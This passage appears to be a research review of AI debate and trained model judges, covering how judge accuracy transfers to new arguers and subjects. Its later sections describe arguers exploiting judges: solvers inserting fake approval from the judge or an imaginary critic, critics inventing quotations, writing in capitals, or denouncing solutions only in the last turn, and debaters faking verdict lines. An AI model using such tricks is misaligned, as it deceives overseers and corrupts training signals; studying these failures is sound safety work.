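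Training on a mixture of debaters, from GPT-3.5 up to GPT-4o, didn't work. George and colleagues guessed that the judge had learned to ignore the debates. This is plausible, since they also found that debates between copies of GPT-3.5 improved the GPT-3.5 judge's accuracy by only about half a point. If many of the training debates contain nothing useful, a judge can do nearly as well by answering from its own knowledge. The failure is discouraging for arguer transfer, because varied examples are the usual way to stop a model from learning the habits of a single source. But George and colleagues mention it only briefly and give no figures, and a larger or better-chosen mixture might have worked.

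George and colleagues also reported that their trained judge was more accurate when the debaters were stronger. Julian Michael, who had led the experiments with human judges at New York University, suggested that the judge's accuracy might instead have depended on how closely the debates resembled its training data. It had trained on debates by GPT-4o, the strongest debater, and GPT-4o mini's debates were less like those, and GPT-3.5's less still. He thought the judge was probably learning something meaningful, because the debaters' Elo scores followed the same order, but he was unsure.

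The reply was that an untrained judge gives the debaters roughly the same Elo scores, and that training a separate judge on each debater would produce much the same graph. The table partly supports this. GPT-3.5 judges reached 69.75% on debates between copies of GPT-3.5 and 73.15% on debates between copies of GPT-4o, and the description suggests that each judge had trained on the kind of debate it judged.

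This is some evidence that stronger debaters are more useful to a judge. But every debater unlike those in the judge's training was also weaker, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a judge loses from unfamiliarity alone. A developer would want to know what happens when the unfamiliar debater is stronger.

The experiment didn't test subject transfer either. The training and test questions came from the same mix of subjects, so a judge could learn from 20 chemistry debates how GPT-4o argues about chemistry and apply that to the next one. Judges can also be less accurate on new questions within familiar subjects. Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that models fine-tuned to judge ordinary answers lost some accuracy on questions they hadn't trained on.

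### A judge trained on human verdicts

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained their judge to predict what people had decided, rather than which answer was correct. They planned to reward debaters according to the judge's confidence, so they needed its probabilities to be well calibrated. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident without this training. It also agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was wrong in half the cases.

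The training data were 851 debates and 760 consultancies from the experiments by Michael, Khan and their colleagues, along with the human judges' verdicts and stated confidence. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong. Arnesen and colleagues used the probability that the fine-tuned model assigned to each debater's name as the next word, because it was better calibrated than the percentage the model could write out.

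In an early version of the project that used one-round debates, fine-tuning raised the judge's accuracy from 69% to 74%. Its Brier score improved from 0.29, which is worse than always saying 50%, to 0.17. The researchers also tried training on the correct answers, but training on human verdicts produced better calibration. A likely reason is that people's stated confidence shows which debates were close, while an answer key assigns 100% to the correct answer every time.

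They also tried two tricks on the judge. In one, the debater with the wrong answer began and ended its speech by restating the question and giving its own answer. In the other, it ended with a line in the format of the judge's verdict, naming itself the winner. Each trick raised the untrained judge's error rate by ten percentage points but had no effect on the trained judge. The training debates came from people and GPT-4 arguing in the ordinary way, so the judge had probably never seen these tricks. This is modest evidence that training on good debates can remove weaknesses the training wasn't designed to fix.

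For the main experiment, Arnesen and colleagues stopped training the judge and trained a new debater, based on the small open model Llama 3 8B. The debater first learned from existing transcripts. It then argued against itself, writing two versions of a speech at a time, and training made it more likely to produce the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. None of the 433 test questions was about a story in the training transcripts, so the judge could not have remembered the plots from them.

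The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the same debater before self-play (p < 10⁻⁶). Since the judge didn't change, the whole gain came from better arguments. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story. Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, but their training didn't make the judge more accurate.

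This is the best of these results for arguer transfer, because a judge trained on debates by people and GPT-4 still became more accurate when a different model learned to argue better. But the new debater may not have been stronger than those in the judge's training transcripts, which included speeches by GPT-4-Turbo, a much larger model, chosen as the best of 32 attempts. The experiment also can't show that the judge's training made its gain in accuracy possible. An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked the successive versions of the debater almost the same way as the trained judge (a correlation of 0.98), so it too might have become more accurate as they improved.

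Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the arguments to see what the judge was using.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, one for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from being able to compare a case for each answer. Letting the debaters reply to each other added little, and the judge was as accurate after one round, before any replies, as after two. This judge seems to have weighed one set of quotations against another, much as Khan's human judges did. That skill might carry over to any subject with documents to quote, such as law or history. It would be less useful for a mathematical argument, where both sides can quote the same definitions but disagree about what follows from them.

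Training on people's verdicts has an advantage for transfer between subjects, because it doesn't require an answer key. A developer could collect human verdicts on questions whose answers nobody knows and train a model to predict them. But the model would learn people's mistakes along with their good judgement. On questions beyond people's understanding, it might reproduce their confusion and be as confident as they would have been.

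### Training model judges since 2024

After their 2024 paper, the Google DeepMind researchers said they were training model judges to be better proxies for human judges, mainly to speed up their research. They still expected to use people as judges when aligning a real system, and said they would want much more validation before relying on model judges. In their 2026 experiments, however, Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters but not the judge.

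The closest recent work trains a judge on single critiques instead of debates. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 critiques of short position texts about AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and other topics. Experts rated each critique on several measures, including how central its target was to the position, how successfully it attacked that target, and whether its claims were correct. Most of these questions have no answer key, so the experts' overall rating serves as the standard. As with frame-of-reference training for human raters, a judge that scores well has learned to agree with the experts, who could be wrong.

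*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, on part of this collection. The model rates each critique from 0 to 9, and its main score reflects how often it ranks two critiques of the same position in the wrong order. Training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Anthropic's much more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers had stopped training early. In one of five data splits, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 in the original run and to 0.053 when they trained for four times as long, on only 262 critiques.

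Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the untrained model gave top marks to 29% of the worst critiques written by AI models and 10% of the worst written by people. After training, it gave top marks to none of them. Harsher marking alone could explain that change but not the better ordering of critiques, so the model must have improved at telling good critiques from bad ones.

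The judge might still have learned to mark down anything that sounds like an AI model, since models wrote most of the bad critiques. The researchers tested this by rewording the critiques, and the improvement remained. It was less consistent when they translated the critiques into Mandarin, though longer training helped there too. They acknowledge that a superficial cue could survive rewording. For example, an empty critique in any language may raise many general objections without developing any of them.

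The collection has expert ratings on several distinct subjects, so it would suit a test of whether judging skill transfers between them. But the reported splits held out critiques, not whole subjects, so the judge was tested on the same range of topics it had trained on.

### What training teaches a judge in a simple game

Experiments with language can't easily separate learning the subject from learning how debate works. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies the general problem of how a trusted but limited verifier can learn to deal with more powerful systems it can't trust. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* examines a version of this problem in which a program plays both sides, extending the 2018 game about recognising images.

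In this game, the judge sees only four of an image's 36 squares. In consultancy, one player names what is in the image and picks all four squares. In debate, an opponent picks two of the four to make the first player's answer look wrong. One kind of judge was trained on randomly chosen squares and not updated after that. Against the strongest players, its scores led to the right answer 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy, depending on the images.

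The other kind of judge kept training on the squares the players chose, and debate's advantage disappeared. On handwritten digits, these judges were right about 94% of the time with both consultancy and the best versions of debate. Some of debate's lead with untrained judges may come from the opponent compensating for weaknesses that training can remove directly. However, this game is an easy case for consultancy, because even random squares are informative and the players don't make arguments.

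The trained judge had mostly learned to accept the first player's answer, while giving lower ratings to answers that the visible squares contradicted. This works only as long as the judge can catch enough false answers that the player does better by answering correctly. If the judge relied on the first player as much in an unfamiliar subject, it would catch fewer false answers, and the player would have less incentive to give the right one.

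One variant does suggest a skill separate from knowledge of the images. The researchers withheld the first player's answer and compared judges that were told which player had revealed each square with judges that weren't. This information raised accuracy from 87.0% to 92.3% in two-turn games and from 73.7% to 85.2% in four-turn games. The judge had learned to treat evidence differently depending on which player offered it. But it may only have been inferring which answer the first player was defending, because the benefit largely vanished when the judge was given that answer.

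### Freezing the judge and changing the subject

Radhakrishnan's proposed test would address both kinds of transfer. Researchers would freeze a trained judge, then train a separate debater to convince it on a new task. A developer would face the same situation when using a judge trained on tasks with known answers to train debaters on tasks without them.

Nobody appears to have published such a test. The existing experiments each cover part of it.

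| Experiment | What the judge learned from | Subjects in the test | Arguers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan | Correct answers | Same collection of stories | Versions of the same model |
| George and colleagues | Correct answers | Same mix of subjects | Same model and weaker ones |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Human verdicts | New stories, same collection | A different model, while it trained |
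| *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* | Expert ratings | Same mix of subjects | Same sources, some critiques reworded |

Accurate verdicts on the new task wouldn't by themselves show that training had taught the frozen judge a general skill. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, accuracy rose only because the debater improved, and an untrained judge might have benefited as much. The test therefore needs an untrained judge facing a debater trained against it in the same way, and a blind judge to measure what the model already knows about the new subject.

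If the trained judge is more accurate than the untrained one on the new task, something it learned has transferred. If the two do equally well, the earlier training taught it only about the old tasks or the old debater. The judge's accuracy could also rise at first and then fall, as the new debater goes from finding better evidence to finding the judge's weaknesses. The experimenter would notice the fall because the new task has known answers, and could use it to estimate how long a developer can safely train debaters against a frozen judge on questions without known answers.

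## Fine-tuned judges on new questions and new models

Most trained model judges read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, which is simpler than judging a debate. Developers use them to score models during training and to choose among several attempts at a problem. Because these judges are common and easy to test, researchers have directly measured how well they judge when the questions change or when a stronger model writes the answers.

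### How comparing answers differs from weighing arguments

Suppose a judge reads two solutions to a mathematics problem, one ending in 36 and the other in 42. Both are attempts by the same model to solve the problem, so the wrong one contains a mistake that nobody is trying to hide. That makes the task easier than judging a debate, where one side may be deliberately defending a wrong answer. But it is also harder in one way, because neither solution mentions the other or helps the judge find the mistake.

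The judge can also ignore the reasoning in the solutions if it can solve the problem itself. Once it works out that the answer is 42, it can pick the solution that gives 42. A judge that does well on new mathematics problems may therefore be good at mathematics, and no better than before at assessing someone else's reasoning. It can't use this shortcut on the questions debate is meant for, because it can't answer those alone.

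Two early studies suggested that fine-tuned judges learn something narrow. In *Generalization Analogies* (2023), Clymer, Baker and colleagues trained reward models, which score a model's answers, on one kind of data and tested them on another. They tried 69 such changes and collected the 15 hardest in the GENIES benchmark. By default, the reward models learned to favour answers that resembled ordinary internet text rather than to check whether an answer followed the instructions. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuned judges could beat GPT-4 on tests resembling their training but fell behind it on other tasks. It concluded that such a judge works as a classifier for one specific task. Both studies used models far weaker than today's.

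### Separating the questions from the models that answer them

A trained judge may do worse on new material because the questions are unfamiliar or because the responses are. Singh and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two causes. They treat what a judge reads as drawn from a question distribution, which covers subject and difficulty, and a response distribution, which covers the ability, style and quirks of the models that wrote the responses. Judging responses from a new distribution is close to what arguer transfer requires. Judging new questions is a step towards subject transfer, though a small one if the subject stays the same.

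Their main dataset has 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. They sorted the models that answered them into two groups. The weaker, mostly older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single attempt, and the stronger, mostly newer ones solved 42% to 50%. For each problem, they sampled 20 answers from a model and paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so a judge couldn't succeed by recognising which model writes better. The answer pairs from the weaker and stronger models covered the same problems.

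Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three open models as judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 24B. They used three training methods. The first trained the judge to imitate correct verdicts, with explanations, written by GPT-4o. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained it to produce explanations that led to correct verdicts rather than wrong ones. The third combined the two. Nine judges were trained on weaker models' answers and nine on stronger models' answers.

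The judges saw every pair of answers in both orders and got credit only if they picked the right answer both times. On this measure, called "consistent accuracy", a judge who guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one who always picked the first answer would score zero.

The ranges below summarise the results as four differences in consistent accuracy, in percentage points, across all the judges and training methods. Only Ministral and Mistral were tested on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects.

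| Measure | Comparison | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | A judge trained on weaker models' answers: its score on stronger models' answers minus its score on weaker models' | −6.2 to −0.9 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| RefreshAdvantage | On stronger models' answers: a judge trained on such answers minus one trained on weaker models' | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| BackCompatibility | On weaker models' answers: a judge trained on stronger models' answers minus one trained on weaker models' | −3.3 to +2.1 | −0.2 to +1.4 |
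| QuestionGen | New questions minus questions from the training, with new answers to both | −10.2 to +0.6 | −4.5 to −1.1 |

Every judge trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, and retraining on those answers always helped. The largest gain was 7.6 points, for a Ministral judge. Singh and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep retraining their judges as models improve.

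### Most of the gain reached stronger models

That is sound practical advice, but a fall in accuracy on stronger models' answers doesn't mean the training failed to transfer, because those answers may be harder for anyone to judge. Comparison with the untrained judges helps to check this. The table gives average scores on new mathematics questions, calculated from the published results.

| Judges | On weaker models' answers | On stronger models' answers |
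|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 31.6% |
| Trained on weaker models' answers | 54.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained on stronger models' answers | 53.4% | 55.0% |

Untrained judges also scored 3.5 points lower on the stronger models' answers. Training on weaker models' answers raised scores by about 19 points on both sets, so on average the whole gain carried over to models the judge had never seen. Training on the stronger models' own answers would have added another four points, which depended on familiarity with those models. Training on weaker models' answers therefore achieved about five sixths of the possible gain on the stronger models' answers, and the proportion is almost the same on MMLU-Pro.

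In George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller's debate experiment, every unfamiliar debater was weaker than the one the judge had trained on. Here the unfamiliar models were stronger, and most of the benefit remained. But the stronger group solved only about twice as many problems as the weaker one, and a developer might need a judge to cope with a much larger improvement. Also, none of these models had learned to write answers that this judge would like.

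Training may also raise a judge's score only by making its choices more consistent. Suppose an untrained judge recognises the right solution in 30 pairs out of 100 and picks whichever solution comes first in the other 70. Its consistent accuracy is 30%. If training only makes it stick to one arbitrary choice in each of those 70 pairs, whatever the order, it will be right in about half of them, and its score will rise to about 65%. It will recognise no more right solutions than before, and its ordinary accuracy will still be about 65%. Most of the gains in these experiments are small enough to have arisen this way.

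Losing a preference for whichever answer comes first is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the judges also trained on explanations of why one solution was right. But that change would transfer perfectly to new models and new subjects, because answer order has nothing to do with either. It would be useful without being skill in weighing arguments. Reporting ordinary accuracy beside consistent accuracy would separate the two.

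Singh and colleagues also tried training an existing judge further on stronger models' answers, instead of training a new one. They used only DPO, and report that it made all three judges more future-proof. On new questions, the Llama judge's score on stronger models' answers rose from 33.9% to 37.2%, about half the gain from training a new judge. Ministral's score stayed at about 55%. Its FutureProof score improved only because it got slightly worse at judging the weaker models' answers, which narrowed the gap. Anyone training a judge should therefore check the scores as well as the gaps between them.

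### New questions in familiar subjects

In mathematics, 17 of the 18 trained judges did worse on new questions than on questions from their training, even though the answers were new in both cases. The average fall was about five points, and the largest was ten. Untrained judges' scores differed by less than two points between the same two sets, so the new questions weren't much harder, and the trained judges had retained something about the old ones.

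A judge that has seen a problem before may simply remember that the answer is 42 and favour any solution that ends there. The largest judge's performance fell the most on new questions under each training method, as one would expect if larger models remember more. Between a sixth and a fifth of the judges' improvement on familiar questions seems to have depended on having seen them before.

A blind judge, which would see the two final answers without the working, would have helped here. If training also made the blind judge better on familiar questions, memory of the answers would explain the difference. If it didn't, the judge that saw the working might have remembered typical mistakes in each problem, which is more useful knowledge but still doesn't transfer to new problems.

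Scores on new questions fell less on MMLU-Pro, by at most 4.5 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that changes of this kind do less harm on questions that test knowledge than on questions that need long reasoning. That may be so, but the judges also had a smaller gain to lose, because training on weaker models' answers had improved their scores by about 13 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 20 for the same two judges in mathematics.

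As in George and colleagues' experiment, the new questions came from the same mix of subjects as the training questions, so the results don't show whether the skill transfers to new subjects. Researchers could check this with the same data by training a judge on 13 of the 14 subjects, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each subject. Comparing the results with those of a judge trained on all 14 would show how much of the gain depends on practice in the subject.

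### Judges trained to reason first

Since 2025, several groups have trained judges by reinforcement learning instead of having them imitate another model's explanations. The judge writes out its reasoning, gives a verdict, and is rewarded if the verdict is right. This makes the reasoning that led to correct verdicts more likely. Training needs only the correct verdict for each pair, so the judge can find its own way to reach it. It might discover general methods, such as checking each step, that work in every subject.

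*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides some support. Ordinary fine-tuning helped judges less on sets of comparisons that required more reasoning, and judges trained by reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuned ones. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) taught the judge to sort questions by type before judging. For a conversational request, the judge writes a list of criteria and compares the answers against them. For a problem in mathematics or code, it solves the problem first and compares the answers with its own solution. The judges in *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also learned to set out criteria and write their own reference answers.

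Writing criteria could help in any subject, though choosing good ones takes some knowledge of it. Solving the problem first helps only when the judge can solve it. Reinforcement learning may therefore produce excellent judges of mathematics that have little to go on when they can't solve a question. *RM-R1* and *J1* report results on broad benchmarks that mix conversation, safety, mathematics and code, so a high score doesn't show how well the judge does on subjects it didn't practise. Singh and colleagues mention this kind of training but didn't include it in their comparison. It is still unknown whether it improves transfer to subjects left out of training.

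Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to an answer in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They trained a model on 700,000 pairs of papers, each with one highly cited paper and one with few citations, to predict which had more impact. The model outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at this, and its skill carried over to papers from later years and to fields absent from its training.

This is transfer between subjects of a kind that none of the debate experiments tested, but it is less clear what transferred. Citations measure attention, and some things attract attention in every field, such as a method that many others can use or a claim about a fashionable topic. A judge could learn to recognise these without being able to tell whether a paper's reasoning is sound. The abstracts were also not written to persuade this judge. If researchers started tailoring abstracts to it, these features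 might stop being informative.

### Whether judging follows the ability to solve

If a judge's accuracy depends only on whether it can solve the problem, training judges separately is pointless, and developers should train better problem-solvers instead. The mathematics results give this view some support. Mistral Small 24B, the best of the three judges both before and after training, was in the group of models that solved 42% to 50% of the problems. Llama 8B and Ministral 8B were in the group that solved 17% to 26%.

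The trained smaller models scored 57% to 58% with the combined method, while the untrained Mistral scored 41%. They solved fewer problems than Mistral but compared solutions more accurately. Training must have added something besides the ability to solve problems, even if part of the improvement was only that the models stopped favoring one position.

Elasky and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They gave an untrained judge a proposed answer and then added a critic, using five pairings of models on programming problems and abstract grid puzzles. The critic was the same stronger model that proposed the answer, and was free to agree with that answer. The third column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score compared with consultancy, on the measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge had done its own checking in a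 sample of its correct verdicts.

| Judge and task | Problems the judge could solve alone | Change with a critic | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, programming | 65% | +7 to +14 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 13% | +14 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, puzzles | 29% | +16 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B, programming | 59% | No significant change | 82% | 31% |
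| Qwen3-4B, programming | 52% | No significant change | 67% | 53% |

On grid puzzles, the two judges that gained most could solve the fewest problems. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that skill at judging depends only on skill at solving. Someone who can't find the rule behind a puzzle can still check a critic's claim that the proposed rule fails on the third example. On programming problems, however, the judge that benefited was also the best programmer of the three. Puzzles may be easier to check than programs, so the comparison between tasks is weak evidence.

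Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the criticism instead of trusting it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The researchers call the pattern a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

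They also tried a more obvious predictor, the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it solves problems. In every pairing, the stronger model was better at checking than solving. It classified 76% to 91% of answers correctly but solved 60% to 74% of problems. This difference didn't predict where debate would help. One reason may be that the comparison overstates skill at checking, since a checker who accepts every answer is right 70% of the time if 70% of the answers are right.

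Training might affect a judge's habit of checking claims differently from its ability to check them. The gpt-oss judge checked much more often without a critic, so it could have checked more in debates. Training might restore that habit, and there is no obvious reason why the training would work only for programming. But carrying out a check by running through an example by hand takes some knowledge of code.

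The habit alone helps little if the critic is no better than the judge. In the successful pairings, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's, as if the judge had adopted the critic's view after confirming it. Removing all rebuttals made no measurable difference. But these critics gave their own opinions. If a critic were assigned to attack correct answers, the judge would have to do more than confirm what it was told.

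### Research proposals and expert taste

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested judgment on a task that, unlike mathematics and code, has no answer key. The task was to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. A model wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. The benchmark keeps only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and rated them at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals.

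Baig and colleagues estimated how well a person would do by comparing these preferences with the ratings of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The ratings matched the preferences 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. The other 18 models scored within the range that guessing could produce.

With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average, so Fable's result alone is no evidence of judgment. Fable also improved with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, which is a better sign. It improved by the same amount when it rated proposals one at a time, but both results use the same proposals, so they are not independent.

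The 19 models had come out over roughly ten months, from late 2025 to the summer of 2026, and only Fable stood out at all. AI in general improved rapidly over that period, but there was little visible improvement on this test. However, 92 pairs are too few to reveal a small improvement.

The researchers' preferences are also a questionable standard. Before the discussions and the filtering, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. From the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of disagreements to different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable, and 17% to somebody misreading the proposal. A model that scores 60% disagreed with the researchers in 40% of cases, and nobody carried out the projects to find out who was right.

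A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that both the researchers and the models had too little time or too few resources. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable wrote fairly little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The models also had no discussion stage, although discussion followed by filtering for confidence had raised the researchers' agreement from 53% to 68%. The objection is reasonable and makes the gap between 60% and 77% harder to interpret, but it explains less well why most models did no better than guessing.

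Some of the models' errors had little to do with the subject. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more correct choices.

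Baig and colleagues also tried showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences, which helped some models but not others. Models often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked, and then picked proposals that used them. That can raise agreement with those ten people without improving the models' judgment of research. It resembles a debate judge learning the habits of particular arguers, except that the models learn the preferences of the people whose choices are used to score them.

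### Knowledge without judgment

Irving and Askell hoped for judges who could evaluate arguments without expert knowledge. The *TASTE* results may show the reverse, knowledge without good judgment. The models have presumably read far more AI safety research than any of the ten researchers, but they could barely predict which proposals those researchers would prefer. If judging well were only a matter of knowing the subject, they should have done better. This makes it more plausible that judgment is a separate skill that training would have to supply. But good judgment might still depend on knowledge, so the results don't show that a judge could do without it.

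Results from a related test suggest a different explanation. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose and interpret experiments. A model proposed experiments on one of eight AI research problems, a separate program ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

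Baig and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5, so part of the contrast may come from differences between models. But the scoring also differed. *TasteVal* scored models by the results of experiments, which soon showed a model when it had misjudged an idea. In *TASTE*, a model judged each proposal without such feedback and was scored on whether it matched the researchers' preferences. Models may have good judgment about research when experiments correct them, or the researchers' preferences may be a poor guide to which research succeeds. A debate judge on a question without a known answer is in the same position as a model in *TASTE*, because no experiment will correct the verdict.

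Baig and colleagues suggest using their benchmark to evaluate methods of training research judgment. Researchers could also use it to test transfer, by checking whether the judge trained on 262 critiques of short philosophical and technical texts is better at choosing between research proposals than the same model without that training. The benchmark would need more pairs first. With the current 92, a judge needs a true accuracy of about 65% to have a good chance of scoring clearly above guesswork, so a smaller improvement would be easy to miss.

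## Judges facing arguers trained to win

A judge can do well against every arguer in a test and still fail once a developer uses its verdicts to train the arguers. In a test, a wrong answer wins only when it happens to come in a form the judge accepts. Training rewards the arguer for each such win, so arguments of that kind become more common.

Suppose a judge accepts a wrong solution in 5% of the ways an arguer could word it. An arguer who tries 20 unrelated wordings has a 64% chance of finding one that the judge accepts. With 100 wordings, the chance is over 99%. Reinforcement learning gives an arguer many such attempts, and if one trick works on every question, the arguer has to find it only once.

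### Three ways to fail against new arguers

Arguer transfer can fail for three reasons. A judge may have learned to rely on surface features of the arguers it trained on, such as a habit of quoting more when they are right. It may judge soundly but struggle with an unfamiliar style, such as very compressed mathematics. Or the new arguers may have learned to take advantage of the judge's weaknesses (judge exploitation).

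| Cause | Errors that appear | How to measure it | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface features | From the first debate, the judge favours whichever side shows the old cue | Reword the arguments, or move the cue to the other side | Training examples in which both sides show the cue equally often |
| New style | Errors are frequent from the first debate, but don't increase as the arguers train | Compare with a judge trained on the new arguers | Practice with the new style |
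| Exploitation | Errors start rare and multiply as the arguers train | Track the judge's approval and the true answers throughout the training | An opponent, limits on the arguers, or retraining the judge on the tricks |

The causes can overlap, since an arguer may exploit a judge by copying a surface feature. Timing is the most useful clue, but only on questions with known answers. Without known answers, rising approval from the judge looks the same whether the arguers are getting better at the subject or at fooling the judge.

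### A frozen judge, with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent keeps a model from exploiting its judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems alone. The model in training started slightly below that rate but soon exceeded it.

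In the version without a critic, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The share of favourable votes was the reward. In the debate version, the same model also acted as the critic, reading the solution and writing a short critique before the vote. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Neither version used the true answers in training. A third version rewarded the model for matching an answer key, to estimate what it could learn from perfect verdicts.

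Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. With a critic, that correlation persisted for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

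The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain was only two percentage points, and the answer-key figure comes from a single run, so a repeat could produce a noticeably different share. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the critic raised the peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

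They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. This seems right, because they could find each peak only by checking solutions against the key. A developer without a key wouldn't know when to stop, and would probably train past the peak. But the debate version used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so some of the delay in exploitation may come from slower training.

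### What the solver and the critic learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments approving its own work, written as if by the judge or an imaginary opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete.

In one of the problems, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. At lunch, a colleague hears only that letter 8 is done. The question is how many different typing orders are possible after lunch. The solver answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would arrive right after lunch and be typed first. But the secretary might already have typed letter 9, or it might arrive later in the afternoon, and counting those cases gives 704. The solver also wrote that "Bob", the critic, could find no flaws, although this version had no critic. The judge accepted the solution. In its explanation,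 the judge said letter 9 was typed last instead of first and didn't notice that both orders were possible.

During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge had not changed, so something in the solutions was making it check less.

The solver didn't develop these habits when it faced a critic, though it still took shortcuts. The critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, which convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, but this seldom won a majority.

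The critic also learned to exploit the judge, by writing longer critiques, which the judge preferred. Kenton and colleagues stopped the critiques from growing by penalising any that exceeded a word limit. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with similar results. They think exploiting the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. However, even 150 words may be too few for a critic to explain a subtle error.

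Other changes to the format did not work. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it judged one at a time. The many trained judges that compare answers may have the same problem. Requiring short numbered steps lowered the peak accuracy and made the later decline worse. In preliminary runs, using critics that were not trained alongside the solver was no better than using no critic.

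Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words. The critic now bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and writing in capitals, and the judge often accepted its claims. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable, and the weakened judge was then nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge had been with a critic and no reply. The solver also turned to capitals and accusations, but its replies seem to have drawn the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

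In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems. Rewards from the answer key then carried over much less well to new problems, while rewards from the judge did so only slightly less well. Kenton and colleagues infer that convincing a judge is easier to generalise than solving mathematics, because a judge may have the same weaknesses on every question. All the questions were mathematical, so the experiment didn't test whether a trick learned in mathematics also works in law, though a trick such as writing fake endorsements doesn't depend on the subject.

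In the other experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when that was its only task, but improved slowly when it had to bring the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict. This suggests that a better judge could have made more use of the critic's ability, although they didn't try training one.

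### Better answers and worse verdicts

At about the same time, Wells and others (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters played both solver and critic on problems from the MATH collection. In one version, the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The solver's answers became more accurate, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. When each side had two turns, the critic would first agree that a solution looked correct, then denounce it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

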